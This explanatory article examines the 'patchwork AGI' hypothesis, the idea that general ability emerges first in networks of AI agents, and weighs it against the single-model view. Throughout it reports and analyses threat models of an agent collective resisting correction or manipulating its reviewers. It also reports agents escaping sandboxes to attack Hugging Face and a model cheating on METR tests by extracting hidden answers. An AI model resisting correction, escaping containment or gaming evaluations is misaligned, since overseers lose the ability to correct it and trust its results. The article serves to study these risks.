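# The patchwork AGI scenario: a collective of AI agents that outcompetes the market and resists correction

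## What the scenario claims and where it comes from

Patchwork AGI is a hypothesis about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first emerge. Much of the research on AI safety assumes that one developer will train one system with human-level breadth, and can test and correct that system before releasing it. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability might instead appear first in a network of AI agents that pass work to one another, even though no agent in the network has that ability alone. They also warn that a group of such agents could gain enough power to outcompete the others around it, and could then use its resources to resist correction.

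### The terms

Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Such a system could draft a contract, plan a family's holiday and find the fault in a spreadsheet without anyone rebuilding it between tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, sets a lower standard, the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. A network of agents could meet the lower standard well before the higher one, so two people might agree on what it can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

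An agent is an AI model with tools and instructions that let it act over many steps. For example, a chatbot can explain a bug, while a coding agent opens the files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Engineers call the instructions and control software around the model its scaffolding. Tomašev and colleagues point out that scaffolding that helps an agent in one field may make it worse in others, which is one reason agents have uneven skills.

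A sub-AGI agent falls short of general intelligence on its own. It may do little more than extract revenue figures from company filings, but the label also covers much stronger agents with gaps in their abilities. When the DeepMind paper appeared, most models could not manage software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. That figure soon became outdated. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. As single agents come closer to general ability, a network of agents has less time to reach it first.

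A collective is a group of agents that exchange work or information and produce results together. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate it with a financial report. Agent A is the orchestrator, meaning that it divides the job among the agents. It asks Agent B to search for market news and corporate filings, Agent C to extract revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D to run code that looks for trends. Agent A then writes the summary. Each hand-over is a delegation, and an agent that receives a task may delegate part of it again. None of the four could produce the analysis alone, but Agent A might not need the others if it had a search tool, a document parser and somewhere to run code. The example therefore clarifies the definition but doesn't show that groups can reach general intelligence.

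Copies are agents that run on the same underlying model, unlike specialists, which developers build differently. Researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs recently put 50 agents, apparently all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, into the video game Minecraft and gave them three hours to build a thriving civilisation. The colony survived but did not thrive. According to *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* in Tom's Hardware, four agents spent 11 minutes choosing who should apply one piece of fertiliser to one block of wheat.

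The distinction matters because a patchwork AGI, by definition, combines complementary skills, and today's collectives often have little specialisation. Genewein and colleagues observe that the "specialists" are frequently one generalist model with different prompts, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Copies can still complement one another if they have different tools or permissions. But if a thousand copies of one model are generally capable together, the model may have been nearly general already. That would look more like monolithic AGI, meaning general intelligence in one model or agent.

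People can belong to the network too. Tomašev and colleagues expect that humans doing narrow jobs, perhaps without knowing the larger purpose, might supply the legal standing, established trust or physical body that software lacks.

### The passage behind the scenario

The warning about a runaway collective comes from section 3.4.4 of the paper, "Anti-Agent-Monopoly Measures", near the end of a long list of safeguards for agent markets. In an agent market, agents trade services with one another. Tomašev and colleagues want these markets to operate as sandbox economies, separated from the outside world by monitored gateways.

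The subsection describes the danger in two sentences, paraphrased here. One risk of patchwork AGI is that a group of agents acquires too much power. Such a collective might then quickly outcompete the rest of the market and use the resources it gains to try to resist mitigations, if its behaviour were harmful and misaligned. (A mitigation is any step to stop, limit or correct a harmful system.) The rest of the subsection recommends that no agent, orchestrator, owner or collective amass an outsized share of power and computing resources, and that overseers inspect any that seem to seek power excessively.

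The passage provides very little basis for the scenario. It contains no model of how the collective would outcompete the market, no estimate of how fast this would happen, and no explanation of what resisting correction would involve. Its only citation for the danger is a 2024 work by Moreira Tomei on autonomous economic agents in capital markets. Anyone assessing the scenario has to reconstruct the steps from the rest of the paper and from other research.

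The wording also does not specify which market the collective would outcompete. The remedy concerns power "within the agentic sandbox", so "the rest of the market" most naturally means the other participants in an agent market. Outcompeting them falls far short of outcompeting the wider economy. But the two are connected by what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it affects the real world, and every channel for that effect is also a possible route out of the sandbox.

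### Four claims

Spelled out, the scenario makes four claims.

| Claim | What has to be true | How it could fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General ability | A group of limited agents can do, between them, any task that people routinely do | The group remains excellent in some fields and poor in others |
| 2. Joint action | The group pursues goals as a unit | Its members trade with one another but share no plan |
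| 3. Market advantage | The group gains money, customers and computing power faster than others can respond | Rivals copy its methods or hire the same agents |
| 4. Resistance | The group can defeat attempts to stop, limit or correct it | Overseers can still cut off its computing power, payments or access |

The rest of the paper offers some support for each claim. For general ability, Tomašev and colleagues point to standard communication protocols, which let agents find one another's skills and route each task to whichever agent does it best. They think general ability could emerge gradually, or suddenly with a better orchestrator. The pace depends on adoption. If agents remain expensive to deploy, the network stays sparse, but if integration becomes nearly free, the network may grow faster than its safeguards. On market advantage, they note that safety checks use computing power and time,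 so careless agents may undercut careful ones. On resistance, they worry that a highly capable system could manipulate its human reviewers or produce more interactions than they can check.

Joint action needs the most care because the paper describes two different kinds of collective. In one, agents form a coherent group agent, as people do when they set up a corporation. In the other, they interact like traders in a financial market, where prices combine scattered information and the market as a whole achieves things that no participant could. Both might count as generally capable, but a stock market has no goals of its own and does not organise a defence when a regulator suspends trading. The warning in section 3.4.4 depends on a collective more like a corporation, or on a network under one dominant orchestrator, so evidence for claim 1 does not by itself support claim 2.

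Claim 3 depends at least partly on claim 2, because if the members of a group undercut one another, or if their separate owners take the profits, the group itself accumulates nothing. Claim 3 does not depend on claim 1. A collective that only traded bonds could still dominate bond trading, and generality would only widen the range of markets it could enter. Claim 4 draws on the resources from claim 3 and the coordination from claim 2, but a weaker form of it needs neither. A scattered system may be hard to stop simply because nobody can find all its parts, which is why Tomašev and colleagues ask for shutdown mechanisms that can track every task an agent has delegated.

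The complete scenario requires all four claims to hold, so its probability is a product:

P(scenario) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Someone who gave each of the four claims an even chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all four at about 6%. This number is only an illustration. Treating the claims as independent would probably make the estimate too low, because they share causes. Cheap and reliable delegation, for instance, would help a group become capable, act together and win customers. Even if the estimate were low, there could still be a danger, since a collective could satisfy claims 2, 3 and 4 without being general. Tomašev and colleagues want their safeguards in place below the level of AGI.

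### Where the idea comes from

The idea that intelligence can arise from simple parts is much older than today's AI agents. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described each mind as a society of small processes, none of which needs any thought to do its job. Minsky was explaining how one mind works, but Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, returns to his book to ask whether groups of AI agents could develop abilities that nobody foresaw.

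The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to groups in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Patchwork AGI has a far lower bar, since it only has to match what people routinely do. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem.

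Tomašev and colleagues cite several forerunners of the idea of a distributed AGI, including Eric Drexler's 2019 report on AI services. Others were working on similar ideas shortly before their paper. In an April 2025 talk, *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, DeepMind research scientist Bullard (2025) suggested that frontier capabilities may emerge from collectives of agents. Bullard presented "coalitional skill games" as a way to study how systems with different skills could form groups for tasks that none could do alone.

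The fullest earlier statement appeared in August 2025 on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. In *The gathering swarm*, Gharbawi (2025), who works in the Bank's Fintech Hub but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that AGI might emerge from many narrow agents without anyone designing it. He compared this to ant colonies, which coordinate through chemical trails that no ant directs; to brains, whose individual neurons are not intelligent; and to human societies. He also drew two consequences that matter to a financial regulator: tests of individual agents would miss an ability that exists only in their interactions, and a network with no single point of failure could keep running after losing some of its parts.

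The analogies support claim 1 better than claim 2. Neurons belong to one body and the ants of a colony are kin, whereas agents in a market may work for competing owners. Gharbawi reports the objection that a distributed system might fragment into parts with conflicting goals, and replies that human societies handle comparable problems through shared norms and institutions. Human societies do show that cooperation is possible, but norms and institutions take a long time to build and do not turn a society into a single actor. His post also leaves out the later steps of the scenario, in which one collective beats its competitors and uses the proceeds to protect itself.

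In the DeepMind paper, Tomašev and colleagues added the economic argument that cheap specialists would create demand for networks of agents. They identified concentrated power within those networks as a hazard and proposed four layers of defence: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. A revised version, in circulation by May 2026, keeps all four layers, including the measures against agent monopolies.

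The idea has since gained support, though not always in the same form. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. Genewein and colleagues instead treat large groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, new AI paradigms and recursive self-improvement. On their account, groups of agents could matter a great deal even if a single model reaches AGI first.

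### What exists now, and three views of it

Nobody has reported a collective that fits the scenario. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns a future, large-scale web of agents, not today's systems. Gharbawi concedes that his examples, which include trading algorithms and traffic-signal control, lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence would need. Some recent events resemble one part of the scenario. For example, OpenAI's AI agents reportedly escaped their sandboxes and broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Escaping a sandbox is relevant to claim 4, but it is far less than winning a market and keeping the gains.

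Three positions compete over what to expect:

- **The group comes first.** General intelligence will appear in a network of specialised agents before any single model has it, a view that Liao, Li and colleagues defend in *Position* (2026) with a mathematical argument that one model must compromise between tasks that specialists can learn separately.
- **The single model comes first.** Developers will reach general intelligence by giving one model more data, computing power and parameters, and capable collectives will then consist largely of its copies.
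- **Many limited agents are safer.** A world of bounded agents whose dealings people can watch and regulate is easier to control than one general system.

The first two positions disagree about the order of events and the last is about danger, so a person can hold more than one. Tomašev and colleagues come close to doing so. They warn of a collective that resists correction, but they also suggest that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model.

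## The case that general intelligence appears first in a group of specialised agents

The argument that a group of agents will reach general intelligence first starts with the unevenness of AI abilities. Doing every task that people do takes perception, reasoning, memory, creativity and a sense of what others are thinking, among other abilities. Tomašev and colleagues argue that no single model or agent comes close to having them all, and that the gaps are often surprising. A model may reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. If different agents have different gaps, a group could have all the necessary abilities before any single agent does.

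A group of agents cannot fill a gap that all its members share. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's standard way of building models needs additions before it can reach human-level AGI, including the ability to keep learning after training. Handing a task from one agent to another doesn't help if none of them can learn on the job, although keeping notes for one another might partly compensate for that inability.

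Tools and scaffolding further increase the differences in what agents can do. An agent with access to a hospital's booking system can schedule appointments there, while a more intelligent agent without access cannot. A tax agent's scaffolding might make it always collect the forms, check the thresholds and then fill in the return, a routine that wouldn't help it plan a wedding.

The group benefits from these differences if it can send each task to the agent with the best skills or tools for it. When no agent is good enough, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the group could split the task, restate it or have several agents work on it together. The group could also get around the limits of a single model. For example, ten agents could each read a tenth of an archive that is too long for any one of them.

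### A mathematical version of the argument

Liao and colleagues try to prove that specialists have an advantage. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. A specialist can settle on the best parameters for its own task. A single model has to minimise its average error over all tasks, and Liao and colleagues call the resulting compromise the "Average Trap":

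error of the single model ≈ Σ αₖLₖ(θₖ\*) + Σ (αₖ/2) ‖θ − θₖ\*‖²

Here αₖ is task k's share of the work, Lₖ is the error on that task, θₖ\* is the specialist's parameters, and θ is the single model's parameters. The first sum is the error that the specialists would make anyway. The second is the extra error the single model makes because its parameters are a compromise between tasks. This extra error grows with the distance between θ and each specialist's optimum, weighted by how sharply errors rise around that optimum.

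In a toy example, a model has one parameter, θ, and two equally common tasks. Its error is θ² on the first task and (θ − 10)² on the second. Two specialists, with θ set to 0 and 10, make no errors. A single model for both tasks has its lowest average error at θ = 5, where the error on each task is 25. If the second task's error is four times as steep, at 4(θ − 10)², the best compromise moves to θ = 8 and the error on the first task rises to 64.

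Their other result concerns how much training data each approach needs. Leaving out constants, they estimate the ratio of the specialists' error to the single model's as K × N^(1/D − 1/d). K is the number of tasks and N is the number of training examples. D is the number of dimensions needed to describe all the tasks together, and d is the number needed for the most complex one. With 10 tasks, D = 20 and d = 4, the two approaches have equal error at 100,000 examples. With a billion examples, the specialists' error is about 16% of the single model's.

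The assumptions favour the group, however. Tasks separate cleanly, the router that chooses the specialist makes almost no mistakes, and the specialists receive simplified inputs while the single model has to learn from the full, complicated ones. A real model also has billions of parameters, so it may store different solutions for different tasks and use the prompt to tell which one applies. The mathematics is a reason to expect specialists to learn efficiently, but it doesn't rule out a single general model.

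### What the group in the financial example can do

Suppose that the financial report in Tomašev and colleagues' example is about a supermarket chain:

1. Agent A plans the work and asks Agent B for recent news and company filings.
2. Agent B searches, and returns three years of filings and an article about rising rents.
3. Agent C extracts the revenue and net income for each year from the filings.
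4. Agent D runs code on those figures, with the news as context, and finds that sales are growing while profits shrink.
5. Agent A combines the results into a report that suggests higher rents as a possible cause.

The agents divide up the planning, searching, extracting, calculating and writing, with one agent responsible for each task, so only the group can turn the client's request into a finished analysis. Giving Agent A more tools might end that advantage. But if Agent A misreads complicated tables that Agent C reads correctly, the group keeps its advantage until a better model is available.

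Financial analysis is only one ability. To be general, the network would also have to handle tasks as different as a tenancy dispute, a week of school lessons and a family's holiday plans. It would have to assemble a suitable team for each request without a person designing the workflow, and succeed routinely. Four agents can form 11 different teams of two or more, while 20 agents can form over a million. Most of those teams would be useless, so a network needs a good way of choosing among them at least as much as it needs more agents.

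*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) sets an easier standard. It argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would be general intelligence, because human intelligence also consists mostly of narrow expertise. On that view, a network could become general by collecting enough experts. But people also routinely learn jobs they have never done before, so a network that can do only the tasks it already has an expert for would fall short of AGI as Tomašev and colleagues define it.

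### Why buyers might prefer specialists

Tomašev and colleagues add the economic premise that a cheaper agent is good enough for most tasks. A company that wants to sort a million customer emails by topic doesn't need a model that can prove theorems. Demand for cheap, adequate agents would produce many specialists, and then a need for software that sends each job to the right one. In this picture, AGI is a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than a single machine that someone builds.

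Current prices give this premise partial support. According to Real Python (2026), Anthropic presented its Claude Opus 5 model in July 2026 as close to the more powerful Claude Fable 5 at half the price. Opus 5 cost $5 per million tokens (small pieces of text) read and $25 per million written, against $10 and $50 for Fable 5. A report that involved reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000 would cost $1.50 with Opus 5 and $3 with Fable 5. But Opus 5 is also a general-purpose model, so a buyer can save money by choosing a cheaper generalist without ever using a specialised model.

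Falling prices also shrink the savings. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year since 2023. If prices fell tenfold a year, the $1.50 saving on that report would be 15 cents a year later. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper. A saving of 15 cents per report would still matter to a company that orders a million reports, as long as coordinating the specialists doesn't cost more than using them saves.

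### How agents find and use one another

Specialised agents can't divide work unless they can communicate. Tomašev and colleagues call shared protocols, meaning agreed formats for exchanges between programs, a "critical enabler" of patchwork AGI. They think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to other agents.

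A shared protocol greatly reduces the work of connecting AI applications to tools. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of 10 AI applications and 100 tools, which could need 1,000 separate connections without one. With MCP, each application and each tool needs to implement the protocol only once.

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps of an exchange between agents. In the financial example, Agent A would first fetch Agent C's "agent card", a file that lists its skills, the formats it accepts and how to log in, and then send the filings. Agent C could answer immediately or open a task with a status such as "working" or "completed". If a page were illegible, Agent C could pause the task and ask for a better copy. Agent A would receive the figures without seeing Agent C's reasoning, memory or tools.

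But A2A doesn't solve the problem of finding the best agent. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) explain in *We Have All the Cards* that the protocol has no discovery mechanism of its own. An orchestrator has to get addresses from a registry, a person who enters them by hand, or a standard location on a website it already knows. The card also contains only the provider's own description of its agent. A digital signature can confirm who published that description but not whether it is true. To send each task to the agent that does it best, an orchestrator would need test results or reputation records from another source.

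Adoption of MCP has grown very quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller. The official registry listed 64,935 MCP servers (programs that offer tools or data to agents) in mid-November, up from nearly 2,000 a year earlier, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Actual use has also grown, with tool calls from ChatGPT users in August at 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

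Most of this activity connects agents to tools, and much of it serves software development. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein followed 177,436 MCP tools from November 2024 to February 2026. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The share of tools that can change something outside the agent, rather than only read information, rose from 27% to 65%. The network can do more than it could before, but its tools don't yet cover nearly the full range of human work.

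The evidence for A2A is more mixed. More than 150 organisations back it, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it on their cloud platforms, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). But Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found only 310 public agent cards when they probed 36.1 million internet domains. Their scan could not count agents that companies use privately, but an open market in which agents hire unfamiliar agents hardly exists so far. Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data told TechTarget, in *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, that companies are still building agents for single tasks. His firm relies heavily on MCP and makes little use of A2A.

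The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, built an assistant from several specialist agents and used A2A to connect three that had to run outside the main program. Eon's engineers would choose A2A again, although it did not pass on the identity of the person asking a question or enough information about the sources for somebody else to check the answer.

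The number of A2A cards may also understate how much agents delegate, because they are starting to delegate through MCP too. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's creators, described MCP Tasks in a September 2026 talk covered by ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* (2026). This feature lets an agent hand a job to another agent behind an MCP server and collect the result minutes, weeks or months later.

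### How the network could become general

The slowest route that Tomašev and colleagues describe is gradual accumulation. One company adds an agent that reads medical scans, another adds one that prepares planning applications, and eventually the network can do nearly all ordinary tasks. No single addition would look like the arrival of AGI, so people might not realise for some time that AGI had arrived.

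The change could also be sudden if the necessary skills already exist and the network only lacks a good way to combine them. For example, a network's agents might be able to do every part of a house purchase, but its orchestrators can't manage more than ten steps. An orchestrator that could manage a hundred would immediately make the whole purchase possible, along with many other long jobs. People might install it deliberately, or an automated process might introduce it.

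*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) offers some support for this route. Chang argues that language models already provide the patterns AGI needs, and that the main thing missing is a layer of control that selects the relevant patterns, checks the reasoning, keeps a record and decides when to stop. In one of Chang's experiments, every leading model tested answered 11 to "8 − 3" after seeing two examples that redefined the minus sign as a plus sign. A small change in context can therefore change behaviour abruptly. But the experiment tested how individual models respond to a prompt, and a network under a new orchestrator might behave quite differently.

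Another problem is that an orchestrator able to break down any task people do, choose suitable agents and notice poor work might need so much general knowledge that it would nearly be an AGI itself. Directing work takes less skill than doing all of it. A building contractor, for example, can run a project without knowing how to wire a house, but still has to know what the house needs. The more unfamiliar the tasks, the more general the orchestrator has to be, and the closer the system comes to monolithic AGI.

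Direct trade between agents would avoid that difficulty. An agent that lacked a skill could ask another for help or buy what it needed. In the financial example, Agent D might buy exchange rates from a data agent, which might in turn pay another agent to check them. Each would need to understand only its own part of the job and where to get the next piece. Some of the infrastructure for this is appearing. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) says that more than 60 payment and financial organisations support the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents. *Holos* (2026) proposes a lasting society of specialised agents as a route to AGI. Direct trade is the purest form of patchwork AGI, since no member has to be close to general, but it depends most on agents being able to find unfamiliar agents they can trust.

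Developers might instead set out to build a modular AGI. Tomašev and colleagues worry less about that case, because the developers could include safeguards from the start.

### When people do some of the work

If a patchwork AGI can include people, almost any group of agents could count as generally intelligent, because a capable person could fill the gaps. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably makes the idea trivial, but reply that what matters is how much the people do and decide. If the collective sets the objectives and coordinates the work, and hires people only for narrow expert jobs or physical tasks, they would still count it as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense".

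In the financial example, Agent A might pay someone to visit a warehouse and count the stock. That person would supply something the agents lack without directing the project. If an experienced analyst instead chose the questions, spotted the errors and decided when the report was ready, much of the general ability would be the analyst's.

Elsewhere in the paper, Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent economy in which people's primary role is "orchestration and verification". People in that role would do much of the coordinating, so such an economy could be highly productive and still fail the paper's own test for a patchwork AGI with human members.

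### Groups of agents as a path to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026, describes groups on the path to artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose members are already general agents. A patchwork AGI would have weaker members, but both kinds of group rely on dividing up work.

The path through groups, one of four that Genewein and colleagues examine, could be centralised or run as a market. Human organisations need layers of management because no chief executive can talk to every employee, but an AGI in charge of thousands of agents might be able to talk to all of them. In a market, prices and auctions would coordinate the agents instead. Specialisation could also lead to further specialisation, as efficiency gains free resources for more agents and narrower specialities. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human history, where Einstein could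 not have developed general relativity if he had had to grow or hunt his own food.

They list two main frictions for this path. Larger groups need more computing power and energy, and therefore more investment. They also need more coordination, which may quickly lead to diminishing returns. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and 40 agents form 780, so quadrupling the group multiplies the possible lines of communication by about 17. In the group of 40, a central orchestrator would need only 39 lines, but it would have to handle all of them itself.

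The first friction may ease with time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so the same budget could run four times as many agents a year later. But they say nobody yet knows whether adding agents uses computing power more efficiently than making individual models larger. If larger models give more ability for the same cost, developers will have good reason to build those first.

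## The case that it appears first in a single model

Developers keep making individual models stronger, and proponents of the single-model view expect one of those models to become general before any network of specialists does. They think a group of agents mostly adds speed. In an essay on agent swarms, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents solve many problems faster but do much less to make AI more intelligent. Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, wonders how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models improve so steadily.

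The view gains support when a generalist beats systems built for a single job. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's results on RoboDojo, a test of how well AI systems control a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, did better than most systems designed for robots. This shows that specialists don't always outperform a generalist. It doesn't refute Liao and colleagues' argument, because their formula favours a single model only when training examples are scarce, as they are in robotics.

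### How much of the December 2025 premise survives

Tomašev and colleagues based their argument on the limits of the models of their time. Most could not manage software tasks that take a person more than about three hours, and no single model came close to the full range of human abilities.

The first fact concerns the time horizon, a measure used by the testing organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model often finishes sooner. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

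In late 2025 METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the paper's figure. Later models soon passed it, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* shows with numbers from METR's data file:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
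| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The three-hour limit was out of date almost immediately at 50% reliability, but at 80% it held for every model in the table except Mythos Preview. The 80% figure matters for delegation, because few people would hand over a day's work with a 50% chance of failure.

The newest numbers are also the least certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The test also had few tasks hard enough for such a model, with only five of its 228 tasks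 being 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

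The second fact has held up better than the first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own work, including the two that lead its capability index. None met its standard for an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown makes a similarly limited claim for GPT-6.2 Astra, saying that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains" (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

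AI companies' internal data show an even larger gap between tests and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares those data with a projection of METR's trend, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is rough because a company's everyday requests may include some that no model could complete.

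These weaknesses leave room for a patchwork AGI only if they vary between models. Epoch's six may all have lacked the same kind of judgment.

When a model's time horizon on METR's tests grows, the model is also getting better at work that is hard to divide among a group. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could split them. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

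A group that includes the best model should be able to do anything that model can do alone, provided coordination doesn't get in the way. The two views therefore disagree about how long a group could stay ahead. Models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, have recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, single models would take a year to catch up with a group that handles tasks eight times as long as its best member can, and four months if the group's tasks were only twice as long.

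### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest known collective of 2026 solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for determining whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit within a finite time, although its energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex then forms, spirals inward and stretches as the speed grows. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

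This settles the problem as the institute wrote it. But many experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force, and it's unclear whether the method could work in that case, according to Scientific American.

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, OpenAI staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. The agents ran on an unreleased model that had been in training only since 28 August. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Staff asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite.

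Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model and used its Codex tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September.

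That was 88 hours after the first agents started. Many of the 10,000 agents joined partway through, and people decided where to send them, so it's misleading to say that 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours.

The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

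### How much credit the group deserves

Brown, who leads the public discussion of OpenAI's multi-agent work, attributed the result to a very powerful model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. He has spent years on multi-agent research, so he had some reason to claim more for it, although his answer is also good publicity for OpenAI's new model.

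Understanding AI suggests that he may have meant that one agent would have found the proof eventually. That could take a long time, since an agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens. A single agent might need far fewer tokens because it wouldn't have to repeat other agents' work or send them messages, but even a hundredth of that output would take five months.

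The 10% figure also can't be a measurement. If producing the proof that week required both a strong model and a large group, removing either would have prevented it, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. A later comparison of teams with single agents included a task that only the team finished.

Nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have been enough. Brown said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000, but OpenAI hadn't tried a smaller group because running thousands of agents is so expensive. TechSpot reports that he expects the cost to fall.

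Even if runs were cheaper, OpenAI would need several of each size, because one success or failure with 1,000 agents could be luck. It would also have to use the same model and prompts throughout, whereas in September the model, the prompts and the number of agents all changed along the way. The agents would also have to be denied access to the published proof.

If the group only added speed, we could roughly estimate how much. Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative uses a rule from economics in which a group of N agents works N^λ times as fast as one agent. Doubling the group doubles its speed if λ is 1, but adds less if λ is lower, because the agents increasingly get in one another's way. Understanding AI reports Ord's estimate that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

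With 1,000 agents, a tenth as many, the work would take 10^λ times as long, or between 3.2 and 5 times, so the 88 hours would become 12 to 18 days. This assumes that Ord's estimate carries over to a stronger model and that all the agents worked from the start, which they didn't. But it illustrates the single-model view's prediction that the smaller group would have reached the same proof a week or two later.

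### Copies are neither specialists nor one mind

All the agents in the Navier–Stokes run used the same model. The hundreds that attacked Hugging Face in July were also mostly copies of a single model. The biggest collectives of 2026 therefore look different from the networks of complementary specialists that Tomašev and colleagues described.

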